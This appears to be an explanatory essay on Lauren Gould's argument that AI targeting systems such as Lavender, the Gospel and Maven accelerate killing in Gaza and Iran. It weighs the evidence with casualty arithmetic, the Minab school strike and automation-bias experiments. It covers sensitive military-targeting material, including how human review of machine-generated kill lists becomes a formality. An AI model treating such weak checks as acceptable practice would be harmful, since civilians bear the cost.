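# Lauren Gould's argument that AI decision-support systems accelerate killing and erode human judgment

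## Gould's argument and the reports it rests on

Lauren Gould is a conflict researcher at Utrecht University who studies wars that states fight from a distance and their effects on civilians. Since 2024 she has argued, mostly with her colleagues Linde Arentze and Marijn Hoijtink, that the AI systems armies use to select targets speed up killing, increase civilian harm and turn human approval into a formality. Civilian harm here covers deaths, injuries and lasting damage to homes, services, livelihoods and mental health. The argument initially focused on Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gould has since extended it to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026.

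Gould challenges a common reply to worries about military AI, which is that a human is still in the loop. This means that a person must approve each attack.

### Remote warfare and the language of precision

Before she turned to AI, Gould spent five years studying the operations of the US Africa Command in East Africa and the US-led war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, according to *Dr. Lauren Gould*, a profile by NIOD, the Dutch institute for war, Holocaust and genocide studies. She is also a senior researcher at NIOD and leads Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research programme on such wars. Its researchers argue that when a country fights without soldiers on the ground, none come home in body bags, so the public at home looks less closely at the war. They add that routinely calling interventions "precise and clean" makes civilian deaths less likely to come to light.

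Hawija, a town in northern Iraq, is the example Gould has followed longest. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed a building there in which Islamic State made car bombs. The explosives stored inside also exploded, wrecking the surrounding district and killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government publicly acknowledged its part only in 2019. The press coverage listed on Gould's Utrecht University staff page, *Dr. Lauren Gould*, suggests how slowly further details emerged. In April 2022 the broadcaster NOS reported a higher death toll than previously assumed. In January 2025 the news agency ANP carried a complaint that a new report on the strike lacked the victims' voices. In April 2026 the investigative platform Investico explained why the Netherlands had apologised but would not pay compensation.

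The Hawija case matters because the pilots hit the building they aimed at, and the bomb's accuracy did nothing to limit what followed. No one has suggested that AI chose the target. Before Lavender, the best-known of the Israeli systems, became public, Gould had already concluded from cases like this that technical improvement and civilian harm can rise together. In December 2023 the newspaper De Telegraaf quoted her in a headline to the effect that smarter technology leads to more civilian deaths. Most of the evidence about AI that she now cites for this view came later.

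### The kill chain and the software inside it

The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. Armies wanted to shorten it long before they had AI. Jones and Kinsella (2026), writing about the Iran war, describe the new AI systems as the latest in a long line of technologies that armies valued for their speed.

Two kinds of AI are used at different points in the chain. An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes one such weapon, a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, Ukraine, after software had identified the targets.

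The Israeli systems in Gould's argument are all decision-support systems. The international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock explains in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), a joint interview with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, that Lavender does not carry out attacks itself. Its results go into other systems for coordination and timing, and from there into the attack schedules of jets, drones, artillery and ground troops. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover Lavender, because a person is still involved between its list and the bombing. Gould disputes how much difference that person's presence makes.

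### What the journalists reported

Almost everything Gould and her co-authors wrote in 2024 about the Israeli systems comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an online publication run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

The earlier investigation, +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* from November 2023, dealt with the Gospel, a system that produces lists of people or places to attack. It drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, together with Palestinian testimony and official statements. The sources said the system could generate targets "almost automatically", and they linked it to strikes on large numbers of homes where only one member of Hamas lived, often a junior one. One source from the army's targets division compared the work to a factory, with a checklist and no time to look deeply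 into any one target. Besides AI, the magazine attributed the destruction to wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on expected civilian deaths. It also reported that the army held files estimating how many civilians an attack on a given target would probably kill.

Lavender became public in April 2024. Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked first-hand with AI-generated targets. They said the system was designed to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, down to the lowest ranks. According to Rehak, it draws on nearly everything Israel can collect on Gaza, including phone locations, call records, video surveillance, payments, movements and family relations. He says it uses positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts from a small group of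 people whom the army has confirmed as militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them, but it has no equivalent list of confirmed civilians. It gives each person a score from 1 to 100. Someone then sets a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a possible target.

The score measures how closely someone resembles known cases, not whether they are a member, so it depends heavily on who those cases were. Fortune (2024) noted that the dataset reportedly included some civil defence workers. The length of the list also depends on the threshold, which people choose.

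The third system, Where's Daddy?, was used to time the attacks. According to Abraham's sources, the army used it to follow listed people and bomb them once they had entered their families' homes, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. Gould has said this system predicts when people will be at home, but the sources describe tracking, which is simpler and better documented.

Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink refer to 13 Israeli officials who worked with the three systems. That number appears to add the seven sources in one report to the six in the other, and it slightly overstates the evidence. The seven included former personnel, some of whom spoke about earlier operations, and nobody outside the two newsrooms can tell whether the groups overlap. All the sources were anonymous, and Fortune stated that it could not verify their accounts. *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary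 film, adds similar testimony from interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The additional testimony makes a hoax or a lone embittered source very unlikely, but it is not independent confirmation, since Yuval Abraham also wrote the Lavender report and had already published some of the same testimony in +972.

### The four figures

Four numbers recur wherever Gould makes the argument. Each has a narrower meaning in the original than in many of the retellings.

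Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and so for possible attack, in the first weeks of the war. That figure does not measure how many people were attacked or killed. Gould and her co-authors conflate being marked with being attacked or killed when they speak of 37,000 life-and-death decisions.

The 20-second figure comes from one officer, who told Abraham that he or she would spend roughly that long on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Other sources also spoke of seconds. In Utrecht University's 2025 interview *Does AI really reduce casualties in war?*, Gould said that officers "had just 20 seconds" to verify a target, which makes one person's habit sound like a time limit. The original version is arguably more troubling, because Abraham reports that the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or why the machine had selected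 a target, and on that account nothing forced them to stop at 20 seconds.

The 90% accuracy rate comes from a manual check that the army reportedly made of several hundred of Lavender's targets early in the war. If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people whom the army itself would consider wrongly listed. Nobody has published the sample, the method used to select it or the army's criteria for a correct result.

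The comparison between 50 targets a year and 100 a day needs the most correction. In their first article, Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink attributed it to intelligence officers describing the Gospel in Gaza. In the 2025 interview, Gould said there were about 50 targets a year before the war and as many as 100 a day during it. Both numbers come from Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff of the Israeli military, who gave them in a 2023 interview before the war began. He was talking about Operation Guardian of the Walls, the eleven-day campaign of May 2021. He said that the army's new machine, once switched on, generated 100 new targets every day, whereas there had been times when the army created 50 in Gaza in a year, so the lower figure describes the lean years rather than an average.

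So the 2025 interview misdates the jump in targets. The claim that AI multiplies targets still stands, and is in one respect stronger, because its source is now a named general, who was proud of the result, rather than an anonymous critic. But the jump came more than two years before October 2023, so it cannot by itself explain what changed then.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. That total is more than twice the number attacked in the whole 51-day war of 2014. It covers all targets attacked, whatever their source, so it does not measure how many the Gospel or Lavender produced.

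### The Israeli denial

The Israeli military rejected the Lavender report. A spokesperson told The Guardian, which had published the findings alongside +972, that the army uses "information management tools" to help its analysts but "does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives". Nover observed in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed, so the dispute is over what the software does.

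Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink cite two pieces of evidence against the denial, both taken from The Guardian. One is a 2023 video in which a senior official of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, talks about using the "magic powder" of machine learning to help identify Hamas targets in Gaza. The other is a 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, which the unit's commander wrote under a pen name. In it he complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets, and proposed a machine that would generate thousands of targets during a war.

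The video is the stronger evidence of the two because it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's flat statement. The book proves only that a man in a position to order such a machine wanted one, although, strikingly, he counted human approval among the obstacles. Gould's argument depends mostly on the 20 seconds, the missing checks and the error rate, and the only evidence for those is the officers' word. The existence of automated target generation, however, hardly depends on anonymous sources any more, given what Kochavi said on the record.

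### The argument in order

Gould has never published the argument as a numbered list. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. AI decision-support systems multiply the targets available to an army and cut the time that people spend deciding on each one.
2. More strikes, decided faster, mean more civilian harm.
3. The people who review the machine's output defer to it.
4. Therefore a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard.

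The conclusion in (4) follows from (1) and (3), because a reviewer who has little time and is disposed to trust the output will not catch many of its errors. Premise (2) is meant to show why this matters, but one can reject it and still accept (4). An army might generate a long list and attack few of the people on it, or spend the time it saved on better checks. The claim in (4) is only that approval by a person is not enough, not that approval is worthless or that armies should give up the software.

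The first article, which Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink published in The Conversation in April 2024, already contains all four steps. They give two reasons for the third step. People tend to regard computer results as objective, and any accuracy rate that sounds reasonably high encourages them to trust the machine. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The article quotes an officer who said that even without knowing whether the machine was right in a given case, "you know that statistically it's fine".

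They also argued that algorithms do harm of a new sort. The features that reportedly counted against a person included changing phones every few months, changing address often and belonging to the same WhatsApp group as a known militant. People who flee a bombed neighbourhood change address and hand their phones to relatives, so that ordinary survival makes them look suspicious. Those who know that they are under surveillance, but not which behaviour the machine will pick out, live in what the authors call "psychic imprisonment". (The article contains one plain slip. It gives 766,000 injured in Gaza, which would be a third of the population. The authors' own figure three months later was 90,830.)

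A longer Dutch version appeared in De Groene Amsterdammer in July 2024 and in the Belgian magazine Knack that August. According to Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones*, the three authors now worked backwards from the harm to the officers who used the systems, and then to the companies and armed forces that had developed them. They added the claim that responsibility shifts from the officers to the technology and from its makers to the end users.

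The 2025 interview contains a weaker and a stronger version of the second premise. Gould says that a faster kill chain "is likely to increase civilian harm". A few paragraphs later, the university's writer reports her as saying that it inevitably leads to more deaths, injuries and destruction. Evidence from several wars could support or weaken the first claim, which is about a tendency, but a single army that sped up its targeting and killed fewer civilians would refute the second. It is fairer to hold Gould to the weaker version, because only that one is a direct quotation.

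Gould's most sweeping statements come from an interview with the investigative website Follow the Money, published on 7 May 2026 under the title "There is nothing remote about remote warfare, conflict researcher warns". Marinescu summarised it for the Romanian newspaper Bursa in *Artificial Intelligence decides who dies; the new face of global warfare*, where the English wording may have been translated once or twice. Gould speaks of a shift "from quality to quantity" and of decision-makers who become mere "administrative stamps". She says armies developed and normalised the system step by step in Afghanistan, Ukraine and Gaza, then used it in Iran, where by her account they engaged 10,000 targets in two weeks. She had also become more careful about the 90% accuracy rate. In 2024 she and her co-authors had taken it more or less as reported and reasoned from the remaining 10%. Now she said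 that there was no verified evidence for the rate, and that what mattered was its effect on operators, who "blame the machine" even when they can see errors in the data.

Gould also went further than before, claiming that improving the kill chain had become an end in itself and no longer served political objectives. Ben Daniel, whose commentary is otherwise similar to hers, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the first days and that AI gave them the means, which would mean that it did serve a political objective.

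*Tracing algorithmic harm: from innovation to deployment and impact on civilians*, a 2026 paper in Critical Studies on Security, sets out this line of work in academic form. The University of Antwerp, where Hoijtink works, lists it among its publications. The Dutch essay follows the same chain in reverse, from the impact on civilians back to innovation. In 2025, Gould and Hoijtink obtained a grant from the Flemish research foundation for fieldwork among technologically advanced armed forces and in Ukraine and Gaza. They had no fieldwork of this kind for their 2024 articles, which relied on testimony that +972 and Local Call had collected.

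## Does faster target selection cause more civilian harm?

Gould herself says a faster kill chain is "likely to increase civilian harm"; the word "inevitably" comes from the Utrecht University writer's paraphrase. She came close to the stronger claim in The Conversation, where she, Arentze and Hoijtink wrote that a 10% error rate across 37,000 decisions "will inherently result in devastatingly destructive realities". But that sentence is about one system used at one scale, so it isn't a general claim about fast targeting.

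Civilian deaths in an air campaign equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed per strike. A faster kill chain allows more strikes. The "likely" version of the claim requires only that armies do not, in practice, reduce deaths per strike enough to offset the additional strikes. The "inevitable" version requires that they could never do so, and Gould does not argue this in either the article or the interview.

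### The arithmetic of scale

The number of people a system will misidentify can be estimated by multiplying the number it lists by its error rate. In a hypothetical case where analysts list 50 people by hand and are right about 80% of them, they list 10 people wrongly. Lavender's reported accuracy of 90% would halve that error rate, but on a list of 37,000 it would still mean about 3,700 mistakes. To keep the total at 10, the software could make only one mistake in every 3,700 names.

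A more accurate system can do more harm than a less accurate one if the list of targets grows faster than the error rate falls. This is the soundest part of Gould's case, and it holds even if officers are careful.

The 3,700 are people on a list, however, and nobody has published how many of them Israel attacked. *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* quotes Israeli experts who say the Gospel and Lavender are used in the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target. If they are right, later steps should remove some of the names. The 90% figure came from a check of several hundred names. If that was a random sample of 300, the true number of mistakes could be between about 2,400 and 5,000 through chance alone. An unrepresentative sample or a broad definition of a militant could put it well outside that range.

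The calculation also leaves out bystanders, who probably matter more than the error rate. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia repeats the allegation that commanders could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking militant, and over 100 for a senior one. If the army carried out 100 strikes on suspected low-ranking militants from a list with a 10% error rate, ten strikes would be aimed at the wrong person. If each strike also killed two bystanders, that would add 200 deaths, and the alleged limit would allow 1,500 to 2,000. Perfect identification would spare ten people. On these assumptions, the rules on how many bystanders the army may kill matter far more than the accuracy of the software.

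### Displacement and "psychic imprisonment"

Gould and her co-authors also describe harms that a count of strikes would not capture, such as displaced people coming to resemble suspects because they often change phones and addresses. +972 took those two warning signs from the 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200 proposed a target-generating machine, not from the officers it interviewed. Gould and her co-authors cite no case of Lavender listing someone for this reason, and the army has not disclosed whether it uses these features.

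This mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown and would depend on whether the army updated the model. A model trained on prewar data would classify frequent moves as unusual. They became ordinary once most of Gaza's population had fled their homes, so someone would have had to retrain the model or give the moves less weight. Sylvia saw no indication that the army corrected its models while using them. He also notes +972's report that the army had stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants, which would have removed one way of discovering the mistake.

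The article's example of actual misidentification involves facial recognition software. Israeli soldiers arrested the poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint as he fled, and allegedly tortured him. The article cites a New York Times report that the software had wrongly identified him and hundreds of other Palestinians as Hamas. The case shows that a false match can lead to serious harm without any bombing, but it is not evidence about Lavender, which is a different technology.

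The other harm is "psychic imprisonment", the condition of being watched without knowing what will count as suspicious, and so being unable to protect oneself by behaving innocently. The surveillance is well documented. Sylvia describes near-constant observation from the air and decades of accumulated data. There is much less evidence for its psychological effect. The 2024 article cites no interviews or surveys about it, and in 2025 Gould introduced the phrase as "what I would call a kind of" imprisonment that she and Hoijtink would explore further.

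Their planned fieldwork would have to separate fear of an algorithm from fear of the drones, informers and bombs that Gazans lived with long before Lavender. Interviews could establish whether people have changed how they use phones, move house or join group chats because of what they believe the software detects. This harm does not depend on speed, since a slow system that watched everyone and kept its criteria secret could also cause it.

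### Policy or technology

Sylvia offers a rival explanation for the deaths in Gaza. He writes that any failure of accuracy or discrimination in the targeting "must be blamed solely on human choices". People set the threshold for an attack and the number of civilians whom a strike could kill. They preferred air strikes to ground raids in order to protect Israeli soldiers, and they chose the bombs. The guided 2,000-pound bomb is precise in the technical sense that it usually hits the intended point, but its lethal radius extends for hundreds of metres. The decision to bomb junior suspects in their family homes, which Abraham's sources described, was also a human choice. An army that selected its targets by hand could have adopted all of these policies.

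The usual reply is that without AI the army could not have carried out its strikes at the same scale. An army that must name a target before each strike can bomb no faster than it can name targets, and the commander of Unit 8200 had complained about this bottleneck. Sylvia himself concludes that the army used AI "to expand and expedite its target cycle". This is consistent with his word "solely", which concerns blame. The army can be wholly to blame for the strikes even if AI allowed it to carry out more of them.

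It is harder to establish how much of the scale came from AI. If the machine that Kochavi described still produced 100 targets a day in October 2023, it would have supplied 3,500 of the 15,000 that Israel attacked in the first 35 days. The rest would have come from lists compiled before the war or from other methods, unless the machine had become faster. According to Sylvia, the army apparently ran out of stored targets and shifted towards dynamic strikes, in which crews attack targets as they find them and have less time to estimate how many civilians they will kill.

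The effect on civilian deaths also depends on what Israel would have done without the software. It might have run out of named targets and slowed down, in which case AI added to the deaths. But if it would have dropped the requirement to name targets and bombed whole areas, AI added few deaths or none. Gould's argument assumes something like the slowdown. Kochavi's recollection of years with only 50 new targets gives that assumption some support because it suggests the shortage was real, but he was describing a period with much less political pressure to attack.

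The two explanations are compatible if policy determines roughly how many civilians die in each strike and AI increases how many strikes an army can make. Loose rules and fast targeting then make each other more harmful. This is enough to support the version of Gould's argument in which faster targeting is likely to increase civilian harm. The version in which the increase is inevitable is wrong, because the same army could have kept the software and lowered the number of civilian deaths it was willing to accept.

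### The claim that AI improves precision

Supporters of military AI expect it to reduce deaths per strike. Project Maven was an early Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written about the project, told Democracy Now! that its chief had won over the leaders of one startup by promising precision and accuracy. In December 2023, when the Palestinian death toll had already passed 18,000, Just Security reported that Israeli officials claimed AI improved estimates of civilian deaths and reduced targeting errors.

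In principle, the supporters could be right. Sylvia describes software that would quickly show an officer how many civilians each choice of bomb and location would endanger, so that the officer could pick a safer option or cancel the strike. He considers the Israeli estimates credible. But even an accurate estimate of civilian deaths does not prevent those deaths if the number is within the officer's permitted limit.

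The published accuracy figures are less encouraging, though image recognition has improved since they were collected. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in poor conditions such as bad weather. Even correct detection can lead to civilian deaths, as a 2019 strike in Syria appears to show. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed near the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, who lost an arm, said the vehicle was carrying him and two friends, all farm labourers, home. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a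 second review.

To show that AI makes its strikes more precise, an army would need evidence that AI-assisted strikes killed fewer civilians than other strikes on similar targets under the same rules. It would have to record which strikes used AI and let outsiders compare those records with independent casualty counts.

The closest thing to such a test comes from Somalia, where the monitoring group Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the totals from Shabibi's comparison of the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after.

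| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the greater number of strikes, and the other 19 to more deaths per strike. Gould would predict this pattern, but it does not establish that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a requirement of near certainty before a strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes AI's contribution almost impossible to isolate. The data do undermine the claim that Maven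 made the campaign safer for civilians, since they contain no sign of it.

### The 2026 Iran war

The war against Iran involved a much more capable system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said that the military relied on it to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* cites Airwars's finding that the United States and Israel declared more targets hit in the first 100 hours than the US-led coalition had hit in its first six months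 against Islamic State.

These figures are strong evidence of acceleration, but they do not mean that Maven discovered 1,000 targets in a day. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years and had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. On the first day, Maven could work through a large stock of existing intelligence, some of it years old.

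One of those old entries was for a site in Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school there. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other reports give totals of up to 175. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

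The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had since divided the school from the base, and that it had a playground and sports markings. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, cites Bloomberg's reporting that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators traced the failure to an analyst's note that went unseen because two systems did not exchange data. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, also reports that the preliminary inquiry pointed to outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

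Accounts of AI's role in the strike changed over the year. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources who said people had made the mistake. The same month, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a fuller account that Bloomberg had obtained by September from people involved in the Pentagon's review. These people said Maven had included the mislabelled site among the recommended targets for the first day, and some staff at US Central Command had trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that took hours in earlier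 wars had taken minutes, and specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff to cuts, had not reviewed the site.

The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People failed to correct the database, and Maven turned the uncorrected entry into a recommendation. No published account suggests that the software misread an image or invented a target. It is still unclear whether a slower process would have caught the error, because extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to compare current satellite photographs with older ones. Semafor reported that reviewers who did not make that comparison would have had little reason to doubt the label, and that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for it.

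Another report, if accurate, would give further reason to attribute the harm to human decisions. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story. The Pentagon's findings might settle this, but it had not published them by 23 October, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections.

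The Minab strike supports a narrower claim than the one Gould makes about whole campaigns. It shows that an old human error can lead to an attack when targeting moves fast and nobody stops to check. A single strike cannot show that the campaign killed more civilians than a slower one would have. It does expose a weakness in estimating harm by counting misidentified targets, since the school would count as only one among more than 1,000 targets.

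### Gaza and Iran compared

The figures available for comparing deaths per target in the two wars are poor. Gaza's death toll passed 18,000 a little over nine weeks into the war. By then Israel had attacked at least 15,000 targets, the number it reported for the first 35 days, and about 28,000 if it kept up that pace. That gives between 0.6 and 1.2 deaths per target. Newswav reported that US attacks on Iran had killed "hundreds" after about a week. Gould's figure of 10,000 targets in two weeks implies about 5,000 in one week, or fewer than 0.2 deaths per target.

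Both ratios include combatants, and early counts miss people still under rubble. The Gaza toll also includes deaths in ground fighting, while the Iranian toll may exclude deaths from Israeli strikes, even though Gould's total of targets includes those strikes. A "target" can be a missile launcher in open country or a flat in a crowded tower, and Gaza is far more densely populated than most of Iran.

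Better counts could narrow the gap considerably. On current counts, the faster campaign seems to have killed fewer people per target, which suggests that rules, weapons and surroundings affect the toll of each strike more than speed does. This comparison doesn't refute Gould's "likely" claim, because the claim concerns total deaths, and nobody knows how many people a slower campaign against Iran would have killed.

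## Why human approval can become a formality

Gould does not dispute that Israeli officers approved the strikes in Gaza, but she, Arentze and Hoijtink argue in The Conversation that the approval meant little. The software proposes more targets than the staff can study, so they spend less time on each one. Reassured by the accuracy rate and the apparent objectivity of a computer's output, the officers end up "merely rubber stamping the output generated by the AI system".

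The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey (a member of Gould's research programme) argued in Opinio Juris (2024) that the speed and scale of AI targeting leave little room for human judgement. Klaudia Klonowska, who studies military decision-making at the Asser Institute, told Cakmak (2025) that a lawyer may misread a high "confidence" score as meaning that a target is almost certainly lawful. Software engineers use the word for an estimated probability, which can be high even when the system is unreliable.

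Much of this is automation bias, although Gould and her co-authors do not use the term in the 2024 article. Nor does it appear in the English summary of their longer Dutch essay or in the 2025 interview with Utrecht University, in which Gould said that officers often "shift responsibility onto the technology itself". Other sources apply the term to the same events, including The Ploughshares Monitor's *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* (2024). Gould's broader wording has an advantage because some of what she describes is not a bias.

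### Lack of time, deference and orders

An officer might approve a target without examining it because the queue is too long for the hours available. Another might have enough time, and even contrary evidence, but trust the software more than it deserves. A third might have permission from commanders to adopt the list unchecked. Only the second case is automation bias. The third results from a command decision, and the officer who skips the check may fully understand the software's limits.

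Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) make the same distinction in *What is Human in Judgment?* They write that if personnel trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because they are following standard procedures, the cause is decisions made higher up, not the operator's bias.

Most of what the Israeli officers said suggests that they relied on Lavender because the army permitted it. According to Abraham, the army gave "sweeping approval" for officers to adopt Lavender's lists. Gould and her co-authors quote an officer saying "statistically it's fine" to show how an accuracy rate leads people to trust a system. But the same officer called this way of working "the protocol", which implies an instruction, and admitted to not knowing whether the machine was right in a given case, so the trust was not blind. Another source told The Guardian that a person would look over the targets before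 each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them".

There is also some evidence that officers deferred to the machine. Common Dreams quotes an officer called B., who told +972 that officers at first checked that the machine "didn't get confused" but at some point came to rely on it. B. may be describing trust that grew with habit, but may equally be describing a change in the rules, since officers justified the lighter checks by pointing to the army's early test of several hundred names.

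The causes can also operate together. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The automated aid made an error, and the crews' organisation had an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

A commander who knows that about one name in ten is wrong and approves the list anyway has decided how many wrong names are acceptable, rather than been fooled by the software. This makes Gould's account less psychological, but AI still plays a part in it. Commanders can waive the checks on a list of 37,000 people only after a system has produced the list, and the accuracy rate gives them a reason to do so. The technology reporter Brian Merchant said in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s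 AI-powered warfare* that AI gives armies "a rationale to be more violent, to be more careless".

### What a 20-second check can catch

The officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch a woman whom Lavender had listed by mistake, but not a man listed by mistake, such as one using his brother's phone. Abraham's sources said that the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none, and any man among them would have passed the check.

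Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,167 hours at ten minutes each. At the reported error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong, and reviewers who caught half of them would leave 1,850 on the list. Confirming the target's sex would catch half only if half of the wrongly listed people were women, which is unlikely because the software looks for people who resemble known militants.

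Fifty officers working eight hours a day would finish the roughly six thousand hours of checking in a little over 15 days. The army could also have limited the longer check to the targets it was about to attack. Israel reported attacking about 430 targets a day in the first 35 days. Spending ten minutes on each would have occupied nine officers, and spending an hour on each would have occupied 54. A proper look at the raw intelligence might take longer still, and analysts with the right language and clearance are scarce in a war. Even so, these are small numbers of officers for an army fighting on this scale.

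The officer's own account also casts doubt on the idea that the queue was too long for checks of more than 20 seconds. Gould's research programme, Intimacies of Remote Warfare, quotes a fuller version in which the officer speaks of doing "dozens of them every day". Four dozen checks would take 16 minutes at 20 seconds each, or eight hours at ten minutes each. Unless other duties took up the rest of the shift, the officer had time for longer checks. If the 90% accuracy rate was correct, an officer who approved 48 names a day would approve about five wrong ones.

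Kahn and colleagues doubt that the checks were so short. They write in a footnote, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, that the early reports of operators having only seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They do not explain why more than one officer described checks lasting only seconds. If they are right, lack of time explains little about why approval became a formality, and the commanders' choices explain more.

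### Experiments on automation bias

It is hard to tell from soldiers' accounts of a war whether they accepted a system's advice out of deference or because they were ordered to. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment, because nobody orders the participants to accept the advice.

In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

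Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with some background and 16% among those with the most. Reliance on AI seems to increase with a little knowledge of it and decrease with a lot. These figures measure reliance rather than error, since it is sensible to drop a wrong answer on good advice. The participants also had reason to want help, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and guessing would have given them 2.5.

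In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
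| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 8.3% figure is more useful here than the headline 3.9% because it covers only the rounds when the advice was wrong. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, AI background, age and sex. On either measure, the cadets deferred to bad advice less than half as often as the public did.

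Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The 44% figure probably overstates this distrust, because the researchers counted everyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it. That would include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. The researchers seem not to have excluded these people. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds, and they analysed 516. They concede that confidence in one's own answer, rather than distrust of the AI, may explain some of the refusals.

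Distrusting a system can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

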